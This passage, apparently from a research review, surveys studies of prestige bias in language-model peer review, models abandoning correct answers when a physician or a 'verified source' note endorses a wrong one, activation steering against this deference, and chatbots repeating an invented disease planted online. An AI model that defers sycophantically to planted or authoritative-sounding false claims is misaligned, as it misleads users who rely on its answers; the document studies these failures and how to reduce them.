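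Many abstracts already had top marks, so a famous name could not raise their scores. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore analysed only the lowest-scoring tenth when they looked for increases and the highest-scoring tenth when they looked for decreases. This selection can create an effect by itself. Suppose every abstract deserves a 4, and each wording of the prompt randomly adds or subtracts 0.3. The lowest-scoring abstracts will all have 3.7. After any change to the prompt, half of them will score 4.3 and half 3.7, so their average will rise by 0.3 to 4, regardless of the author. The average for the highest-scoring abstracts will fall by the same amount.

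Running every prompt twice gave identical scores, which shows only that the models were consistent when the prompt stayed the same. The study lacked a version with an ordinary name for comparison, so it adds little to the evidence from economics, where random names provided that comparison.

### Audits that found little or nothing

The earliest of these audits found one of the smallest effects. In *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) combined 30 medical abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject them. Shen, Wang and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* that acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percent between higher-status and lower-status affiliations, compared with 12.5 percent in earlier reports on human reviewers.

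Shen and colleagues then ran their own test on 200 papers about organ transplants. Five open models guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each paper came from when it listed no affiliation, a prestigious one or a less prestigious one. None showed a statistically significant bias, though two came close (p-values of 0.054 and 0.08).

The test was not very sensitive. The most accurate model placed only 35 percent of papers in the right quarter, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The less prestigious affiliation, the Walter Reed Army Institute, is itself fairly well known. The analysis also treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated, which makes a small shift within the same paper harder to detect.

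*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the most thorough null result. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 submissions that were too recent to be in either model's training data. Each paper appeared with no author details, with highly ranked institutions, or with invented institutions that sounded small.

| | No author details | High prestige | Low prestige |
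|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL's average score | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large's average score | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

However, these models barely responded to quality either. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models read the text without its figures, their averages for every group of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2. Since the models scored bad and good papers almost the same, their scores were unlikely to change much with the author's name.

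Alharbi also tested whether prestige makes a model check less carefully, which is a closer test of credulity. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as an abstract that reported a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results gave 2.25. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper. Prestigious institutions did not significantly change the odds of finding an error, though the estimated odds were slightly higher.

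The orthopaedic reviewers in Okike's trial also found as many errors under famous names as without names, but they found so few that a difference would have been hard to detect. The 145 errors here allow a somewhat better test. These models often accepted false statements whoever the author was, so they were credulous but did not show prestige bias.

### Judging people instead of papers

In tasks other than peer review, higher status can count against someone. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul and colleagues had models play a professor deciding who should receive an article, a dataset or a CV. They also varied the requesters' seniority. Most models favoured PhD candidates over undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and tenured professors. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured tenured professors when the request was for a CV.

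Seniority therefore raised an author's rating in the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues but usually didn't help a requester here. The models seem to have treated seniority as a sign of ability when they judged a paper, and as a sign of less need when they shared out something scarce. A model that prefers high-status authors in reviewing may not show the same preference in other academic decisions.

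The large models also differed from people in preferring requesters from poorer countries. In an earlier experiment with real emails, researchers were less likely to send paywalled articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. Claude sometimes refused to choose, usually explaining that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination.

When a model judges a person, prestige can be part of what it is supposed to assess. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score candidates for jobs, grants, loans and other opportunities on a scale of 0 to 10. Candidates from MIT scored 0.34 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Candidates published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than those published in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez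 edits.

Publishing in *Nature* is an achievement, so a committee hiring a scientist could reasonably value it, though it is little evidence of whether someone will repay a business loan. A paper audit removes this justification because it attaches different names to the same text.

### Recognising the authors of anonymous papers

A journal could try to avoid the problem by removing the names, but a model may still recognise the authors. GPT-4o-mini did so for six of the ten *PNAS* papers before Howell and colleagues reworded them.

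Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested models on papers that appeared after the models' training. They gave the models each paper's title, abstract and five possible authors, four of whom worked on similar topics but had not written the paper. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42 percent of the time and Llama 3 70B about 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

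Twenty graduate researchers did the same task with five papers each and were right only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model did about twice as well as chance. This is more informative than the comparison Gloire and Mitra stress, that the model did nearly four times better than people, because people who did worse than guessing are a poor baseline.

The models did about equally well with junior and senior authors, so they seem to have relied on the match between an abstract and a researcher's usual subjects rather than fame. They did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields.

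The experiment shows that an abstract contains clues to its author, but it doesn't show that a model uses them when scoring a paper, since a model reviewing a paper isn't asked to guess the author from a list of five. If models do use these clues, audits that compare named with anonymous papers will underestimate the effect of names, as happens when human reviewers work out who wrote an anonymous paper. Alharbi removed the reference lists and acknowledgements to reduce this risk, but a real reviewer would want to check that material.

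### Newer models and the missing human comparison

All the models in these peer-review audits date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from a study of paper recommendation, *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were less affected by swapped credentials than the small open models were. The study ran its three frontier models without extended reasoning, and it notes that access to the full papers could reduce the bias.

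*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested newer models as reviewers, but it varied the writing rather than the authors' names. GPT-5.5 favoured writing associated with native English speakers by a ratio of 6.8 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.3 to 1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by 2.2 to 1. Like win rates, these ratios show how consistent a preference is but not how large it is. Adding hedges to confidently written versions of 504 papers lowered the scores that all three models gave. Removing the names from a paper would not remove the preference for native-sounding writing, which may disadvantage authors at universities where few people are native speakers.

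No study has yet asked people and models to review the same papers under the same changed names. Alharbi's human scores came from double-blind reviews, so they don't measure how names would have affected the reviewers' judgments. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that, without a human comparison, they can't say whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than people's.

Listing a less prestigious university raised rejections from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, which multiplied the odds of rejection by about 1.08. That is within the range the human trials found for universities, and far below the threefold effects of the Nobel laureate and the eminent surgeons. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini was judging papers that a leading journal had already accepted, while the finance reviewers had an unpublished manuscript. Pataranutaporn and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

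### Prejudice or a sensible inference

Howell and colleagues reject the defence that an editor with limited space might reasonably favour the laboratory likely to produce stronger work. GPT-4o-mini had no such limit because it judged each paper separately and could have accepted them all.

That answers the defence from limited space, but the model still didn't know that the affiliations were random. A reader in that position who can't judge a paper perfectly could sensibly combine two estimates:

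estimated quality = w × (quality suggested by the text) + (1 − w) × (average quality of papers from that source)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is how far the reader can rely on their own reading. When only the name changes, the first part stays the same, so:

justified effect of the name = (1 − w) × (difference in average quality between the sources)

Suppose leading economists' papers are on average 1 point better than other papers on the six-point scale. The justified effect would be 0.8 points for a reader with a w of 0.2, 0.4 points for one with a w of 0.6, and 0.1 points for one with a w of 0.9. Nobody has measured w or the true difference in quality, so GPT-4o-mini's 0.39 points could be about right or several times too large.

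The effect of an author's university is harder to defend. Wu and colleagues estimated that a university's prestige was unrelated to whether its psychology papers would replicate. If that holds in other fields and reviewers mainly judge reliability, the difference in the formula is close to zero, and so is the justified effect. But reviewers also judge originality and importance, and papers from leading universities may well be more original and important on average. The extra penalty for women at less prestigious universities would need a further justification, which Howell and colleagues' data don't provide.

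The formula also implies that a sensible reader should rely less on the author's name as they read more of the paper. Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed Gemma between 0.1 and 100 percent of each anonymous paper. With 1 percent or less, it rated papers from higher- and lower-ranked journals about the same, but with half or more it rated papers from higher-ranked journals better. Researchers could repeat this with famous and unknown names on the papers. The names' effect on the ratings would shrink as Gemma read more if it were making a sensible inference, but could stay the same size if it were prejudiced.

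Alharbi's results suggest that models don't follow the formula closely. The two models could barely tell rejected papers from accepted ones, so their w was low. A sensible reader in that position would have given the institutions more weight, but the models gave them almost none. A small prestige effect can therefore come from a model that judges the text well or from one that gives nearly every paper the same score.

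Even when a model is justified in adjusting its review for the author's name, the adjustment doesn't help an editor who already knows the name and will count it again. Howell and colleagues recommend removing names and affiliations before the model sees the paper, because software can do this reliably, whereas telling the model to be fair often has superficial or unstable effects.

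## How models respond when an authority endorses a wrong answer

Researchers can measure a model's credulity by asking questions whose answers they know. They add a line saying that an authority endorses a wrong answer, then count how often the model abandons the right one. Models often do, and more readily when the endorsement comes from a physician or a "verified source" than when it comes from a student. In the largest test, the prestige of a cited journal made little difference, although that test could have missed an effect.

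### When the source is all a model has to go on

A model that knows nothing about a question can reasonably rely on the source. Schuster and colleagues created this situation with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, such as two equally plausible birth dates for the same person.

They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer. Google's Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models, favoured government agencies over unattributed information by an average of 29.6 points. If it gave each version 50 percent without sources, it would give the agency's version 79.6 percent when the other carried the label "No source available":

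source preference = 0.796 − 0.500 = 0.296

It preferred agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points. Eleven of the 13 models ranked institutions above individuals.

A preference of this kind can be correct. Suppose a government agency is right 80 percent of the time and a social media user 60 percent, and they give conflicting answers, one of which is true. The probability that the agency is right is:

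(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The models' response to repetition is harder to defend. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
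| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Two users who agree are better evidence than one if they found the answer independently. But when one table named both users, the models' preferences barely changed, and they still favoured the government version. When the same user's table appeared twice, which adds no evidence, all 13 models switched to favouring the social media version. In Gemma 3 4B, this repetition turned the 3.4-point preference for government into a preference of about 30 points for social media.

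Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition reduced the problem, but they often still preferred the less credible source. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also told it to consider credibility. This cut the effect of repeating unattributed information by 79 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the model's original preference for government sources over unattributed information.

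Most models also picked an answer even when they had no good reason to prefer one. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", OLMo 2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2 percent and Qwen2.5 72B gave it 40 percent. The models had to choose without reasoning first, so they might have been more cautious in an ordinary conversation.

### The rank of the person endorsing the answer

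Deferring to an authority can lead a model to answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly by itself. *Who Endorsed It?* tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in medicine, law and algebra. Each question was followed by a line saying that a person of one of four ranks endorsed a particular answer, which was either right or wrong.

The effect of rank is clearest in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Without an endorsement, the model correctly answered 54.3 percent of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

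| Person endorsing an answer | Accuracy when that person is right | Accuracy when that person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A wrong endorsement lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 points when it came from a physician. When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model did worse than random guessing among four options. It also became more confident overall, although evidence against a reader's first answer would normally make them less sure.

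When a first-year medical student endorsed the right answer, accuracy fell by 12.7 points, as if the endorsement were evidence against it. Two Gemma models also did worse when the student was right. Such a student presumably does better than guessing, so this is excessive distrust of a low-status source. The reviewers who were harsher on Inoua's manuscript than on the anonymous one made a similar mistake.

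The effect of rank was less regular in algebra, where DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 21 points when a high school student endorsed a wrong answer and by 23 when a professor did.

The physician's influence may still be worth having. A right endorsement added 38.1 points and a wrong one removed 35.6, so the model gains overall if the physician is right with a probability p that satisfies:

38.1 × p > 35.6 × (1 − p)

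This holds when p is above 48 percent. With a physician who is right 80 percent of the time, the model would gain about 23 points. The large drop therefore shows how far the model will follow a physician, but it doesn't show that ignoring physicians would be better. The model would do better to follow them mainly on questions where it is unsure.

*Who Endorsed It?* also concludes that reasoning models are about as susceptible as ordinary ones, but its method is a poor test of this because the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, without having the model write out its reasoning. One reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, got only 25.7 percent of the MedQA questions right without an endorsement, about the same as guessing. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested step-by-step reasoning on medical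 questions and found that it only partly reversed the effect. Three small models again deferred more to higher ranks.

Rank seems to matter much less when users claim it for themselves. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models on questions from 57 academic subjects, with the user stating a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert such as a professor changed a model's agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal representations of these users largely overlapped, so they seem to have barely encoded the claimed expertise.

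Both experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, users' claims about themselves had little effect on the model's answers. On MedQA, however, its accuracy rose by 62.6 points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 3.5 points when a first-year student did. Perhaps models have learned that anyone can claim to be an expert, whereas they treat a statement about a third person more like a fact. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also used different questions and wording.

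### A note from a "verified source"

An endorsement can persuade a model without naming anyone. Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a reply in one short sentence. Before some questions, they placed the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong option. They counted how many previously correct answers changed to the wrong one.

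| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

Many of these questions were easy for the models. For example, Qwen3.5 correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn after reading the note. Gemini's result shows that a model can resist such notes almost completely, though the 0.6 percent figure covers only the 77 percent of its replies that Kumar and Chopra's software could interpret.

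Stronger wording generally made the notes more persuasive. Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 13 percent of the time with a note that one source suggested it, 21 percent with a note that it was strongly suggested, and 67 percent with a note citing a verified source. None of these notes named an institution or gave evidence. The models were responding to a claim that someone had checked the answer, which is different from prestige.

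Kumar and Chopra compared a verified source's endorsement of a wrong answer with that of a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure" of the same answer. The source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user did not raise it. Grok's rate rose by 79.6 points with the source and 0.8 with the user. Developers may have trained these models to resist users who insist on something false, without teaching them the same caution towards sources. In OLMo 2, the two endorsements had similar effects.

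The user's wording was less certain than the note's, which may explain some of this difference. The position of the endorsement is unlikely to explain it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models deferred up to 9.9 points more when an authority's wrong claim came after the question. Kumar and Chopra put the source's note before the question and the user's claim after it, so the order should have favoured the user. The token-level study also found that several agreeing authorities had more influence than one.

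### Whether models treat sources and users differently inside

To find out whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are the same habit, Kumar and Chopra examined the models' activations. These are long lists of numbers that represent each fragment of text as it passes through the model's layers. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a source's endorsement, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without one. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction associated with the endorsement. They can remove it from the activations while the model is working:

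new activations = old activations − (overlap with the direction) × direction

For example, if the activations were just two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction was (1, 0), the overlap would be 3, and removing the direction would leave (0, 4). The model keeps all the information that does not lie along that direction.

One direction for sources and another for users separated the two habits clearly in Qwen3.5, but less clearly in two other models.

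| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 points | +8 points |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 points | −16 points |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64 points | −37 points |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0 points | −34 points |

Removing the user direction had little effect on deference to sources in either model. But in OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did, so deference to sources and agreement with users are only partly separate. OLMo 2 provides no clear evidence, because removing a direction associated with its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did.

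The source and user directions also point almost the same way. In GPT-OSS their similarity was 0.995, where 1 means identical, so removing one from the other would leave only about a tenth of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents that an endorsement is present, and the small remainder represents who made it. They did not isolate the two parts well enough to confirm this.

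A second experiment also supports the separation. Kumar and Chopra removed what source and user prompts had in common, leaving a direction that represented the difference between them. They then shifted the activations along this direction without changing the prompt. When a source made the claim, shifting towards the user end made the three models less likely to accept it and closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap between the two kinds of endorsement. When a user made the claim, the opposite shift made the models more likely to accept it.

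### Reducing deference by changing activations

If a direction causes deference, removing it might help models resist false endorsements. Kumar and Chopra tried this with a direction based on both right and wrong endorsements. On trivia questions, removing it cut Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source from 42.7 to 5.2 percent. The effect was smaller in the other models. Agreement fell from 59.9 to 44.0 percent for GPT-OSS, from 83.4 to 64.0 percent for OLMo 3.1 and from 82.8 to 53.3 percent for OLMo 2, and it barely changed for Gemma 4.

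These figures may be optimistic, because Kumar and Chopra reported the best of several settings they tried. Their software also counted some replies as corrected when the sentence was still wrong. One reply from OLMo 3.1 gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959, then gave the correct year, 1961, after an answer marker.

The researchers found no loss of accuracy on two tests of general ability, but the tests were small enough to miss losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. They also did not check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source. A model that ignored every endorsement would resist the false ones but would also lose the help of reliable experts.

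*Who Endorsed It?* instead built a direction from writing style, by taking the models' average activations for correct answers written like a professor's and subtracting those for correct answers written like a high school student's. Neither set of answers mentioned anyone's rank. Subtracting this direction from the models' activations restored much of the accuracy they had lost when physicians endorsed wrong answers. This suggests that models represent an expert's title and an expert's way of writing similarly, which would fit the preference for formal text in the training experiments.

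But in later work involving two of the same researchers, Joswin and colleagues found that subtracting an average direction did little to restore correct answers. According to Kumar and Chopra's account of that work, activation differences calculated separately for each question reproduced many of the changed answers. The effect of authority may therefore vary too much between questions for a single direction to capture it.

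Joswin and colleagues also traced the answer through the model's layers and found that a late layer erased the representation of the correct answer, more strongly when the endorser had a higher rank. Because the model isn't just withholding the correct answer to be polite, asking it to be more candid might not be enough.

### Citations and the prestige of journals

Journal prestige, by contrast, made little difference in AuthorityBench, the set of 220,564 prompts that Khurana and colleagues built to test the effect of citations. Error rates for invented citations differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the four tiers of venue prestige, depending on the model, and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in a low-ranked journal.

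Adding an invented citation at all had a larger effect, which depended on whether the claim was true.

| Model | Change in errors on true claims | Direction of change on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More errors |
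| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | No clear change |

The citation seems to have made the first three models more likely to reject claims, whether true or false. This would increase their errors on true claims and reduce their errors on false ones without making them better at telling the two apart. The evidence is weakest for Claude, whose errors on false claims fell by 6.5 points from a baseline that the study does not clearly identify. Without citations, Claude made errors on 17.0 percent of false claims and 24.7 percent of all claims. If the baseline was 24.7 percent, Claude did slightly worse on false claims with a citation than without one.

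It is also hard to tell what kind of error the models made. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response contained a "hallucination". Human annotators rated 1,500 of the responses, and agreement was high. But a single yes-or-no label can't distinguish a model that is too suspicious and wrongly denies a true claim from one that is too trusting and accepts the claim but adds false details about the invented article.

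This measure could also hide an effect of prestige. Suppose citing *Nature* makes a model 5 percentage points more likely to accept any claim. It will then make 5 points more errors on false claims and 5 points fewer on true ones, so its average error rate will stay the same. The published comparison of tiers appears to combine true and false claims, so it can't rule this out. Reporting acceptance rates separately for true and false claims would show whether prestige has this effect.

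The real citations for general knowledge claims also came from other fields. The claims were taken from a Wikipedia-based dataset that had no suitable academic references, so Khurana and colleagues used authors, venues and years from their science, law and medicine citations. A model might therefore see a fact about a film attributed to an unrelated medical paper, which is a good reason to distrust the citation. This makes general knowledge a poor test of whether real citations cause errors. The invented citations didn't depend on finding suitable references, but half of them were also from a different field than the claim.

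Models made the most errors on true general knowledge claims with invented citations, with an error rate of up to 78 percent for Llama. Legal claims were much less affected. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two worst citation formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six. Kumar and Chopra's note also opened with "According to".

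### Sources that a model should ignore

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether a source needs authority for models to believe it, using invented facts about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. In one pair, the encyclopedia gave an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a fan fiction character remembered it as $9.5 billion.

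The models had instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often they failed.

| Failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from fan fiction when no better source was available | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Not giving *Britannica*'s answer when fan fiction contradicted it | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Including a fact from fan fiction in a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

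OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the fan fiction when the two disagreed, so they could distinguish the better source. But when fan fiction was the only source of an answer, they failed to use that distinction and repeated the answer almost every time instead of responding that they didn't know.

Gemini, for example, began its reasoning on one summary by noting that fan fiction was not factual and calling for caution. It later mentioned grants that only the story had described, and its final summary named the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models gradually lose track of their own warnings during long reasoning.

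In a version with real news articles, Gemini failed to give the answer from Reuters, the more reliable source, 24 percent of the time. Ahdritz and Kleiman counted "I don't know" as an error, however, and Gemini gave that response in 22 percent of cases, so it seldom repeated the unreliable article. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In an earlier experiment, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested what makes a document convincing to a model when it carries no source label (*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*). They collected web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

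A passage's relevance to the question affected its win rate most. Adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although it provided no new evidence. Scientific references and other features that people associate with credibility had little effect on the win rate or even lowered it. By contrast, LLM judges often reward references when comparing the quality of two answers. When a model has to answer yes or no, its choice may depend mainly on how directly a passage addresses the question, and little on how well the passage supports its answer.

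Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and told them to use only the passages. More recent models still have trouble with the same questions. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini conflicting documents on 100 of those questions. About 51 percent of the claims in its answers were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other. That figure would generally exclude claims that acknowledged the disagreement. Asking for a more balanced answer lowered it only to 50 percent.

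### Why rank might matter more than a journal's name

The simplest explanation is that a person's rank predicts accuracy better than a journal's does. A physician is much more likely than a first-year student to answer a medical exam question correctly, whereas the replication record gives little reason to trust a claim more because it appeared in a higher-ranked journal. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and sources are as likely to reject a false claim as to accept a true one. An endorsement from a physician who is right 85 percent of the time should raise that chance to 85 percent, and one from a student who is right 45 percent of the time should lower it to 45 percent. If high-ranked journals are right 53 percent of the time and low-ranked ones 50 percent, the journal's name should change the result by only 3 points. On this account, models would be right to respond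 to a person's rank and mostly ignore the journal.

But models don't always ignore a journal's prestige, since venue was the strongest status cue when they chose which papers to recommend. This may be because recommending a paper means choosing among several, and venue can decide between papers that otherwise seem equally good. AuthorityBench gives a model one claim with one citation, so it has no other journal to compare.

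The wording also differs. "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B" states which option the expert supports. A citation shows only that a paper exists, and a model may not treat that as evidence that the paper supports the claim. The "verified source" note presents the answer as already checked, much like the answer key in *GradeTrap*.

A better comparison would use the same questions for all these cues. Researchers could pair a claim from a leading journal with a contradictory claim from an obscure one, then replace the journals with a physician and a student. If the journals still made no difference, the task-based explanation would be wrong.

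### When it is reasonable to follow a "verified" note

Whether a model should follow a note depends on how sure it is of its own answer. Suppose a question has two options, the model is right with probability c, the source is right with probability s, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the source is right is:

P(source is right) = (1 − c) × s / ((1 − c) × s + c × (1 − s))

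When a model and a source disagree, the model should give the source's answer a probability above 50 percent only if the source's accuracy is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer. A model that is 90 percent confident should give the source's answer a probability of 31 percent if the source is right 80 percent of the time, and 84 percent if it is right 98 percent of the time.

Grok answered about 91 percent of the trivia questions correctly without a note, but with one it gave up 87.5 percent of those correct answers. It was presumably surer of some answers than others, so it would have been sensible to switch mainly on the hardest questions. Switching as often as it did is reasonable only if "verified" means almost infallible.

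Anyone can write the word "verified", however, so a model should also consider whether the label is genuine. Suppose a truly verified source is right 98 percent of the time, and a falsely labelled one is no better than a coin toss. If 70 percent of such labels are genuine, the source's overall reliability is:

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.84

A model that is 90 percent sure of its answer should then keep it. If only 20 percent of labels are genuine, reliability falls to 60 percent. It could drop below 50 percent if someone is deliberately planting false claims. A model should therefore trust the same note more in a patient's record that a hospital controls than on an unfamiliar web page.

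Models seem less likely to accept a false endorsement when it appears in a retrieved document instead of a note in the prompt. When Kumar and Chopra made this change, Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers fell from 85 to 41 percent and GPT-OSS's from 98 to 70 percent. Even the lower rates are high for questions that the models could usually answer without help.

A model can also point out a conflict between its own knowledge and the source. For example, it could say that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus but that the note says Saturn. Kumar and Chopra asked for one short sentence, which left little room for such a warning, so models may mention the conflict more often in ordinary use.

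## False medical claims presented as research papers and hospital notes

Outside experiments, false claims are more likely to appear in documents that look like the work of a scientist or doctor than with a note saying that a verified source endorses them. In 2024, a Swedish researcher posted two such documents about a disease that didn't exist, and chatbots described it as real. A much larger study in 2026 found that models accepted false advice in hospital notes about five times as often as false claims from social media. Both results suggest that models trust text that looks professional, but neither experiment isolated the effect of a document's form.

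### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets from the web into chatbots. She invented a condition called bixonimania and left mentions of it online, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The condition supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light. Even the name was a clue that the condition was fake, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

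According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claimed that the condition affected about 1 in 90,000 people and that software could detect it in photographs with 92 percent accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial in which people spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp. After four weeks, the pigmentation around their eyes had supposedly increased by 15 percent.

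Both preprints contained obvious signs that they were fake. The results section of the first included the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second described recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both listed the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" as a funder, and the acknowledgements in the first mentioned a professor at Starfleet Academy who had provided a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and the author's university does not exist.

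The abstracts contained none of these jokes, so someone who read only the abstracts would have had to notice subtler errors. Both abstracts gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly the range from green to red. The second also mentioned people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", although the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

Smithsonian magazine relays several chatbot answers from April 2024 that the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* two years later. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. La Nación (2026) adds that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave the figure of 1 in 90,000.

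When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

Chatbots could make the error more easily when a question named the disease. A search for an invented word finds only the pages that use it, so a chatbot would have seen no disagreement about whether the disease was real. Similarly, the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested usually repeated a fact from fan fiction when they had no other source for it.

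The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe dark circles reported more screen time. When they discussed this result, the researchers described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited the second preprint. Their reference list included its full title, which ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

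It is unclear whether they had read the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI tools and don't read the sources they cite. She also thinks the article made chatbots treat the disease as better established, but she gives no before-and-after measurements.

The article was more deceptive than the preprints in one respect, because it had real authors, real patients and approval from an ethics committee, and its sentence about bixonimania contained no jokes. A model that read only this article could not have found the admissions of fakery. It could at most have noticed that the claim rested on a single preprint.

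### Training or web search

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, which supplies much of the training text for language models. But many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and the dates suggest that the earliest answers came from search.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT discuss the disease |
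| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | *Cureus* publishes the article that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
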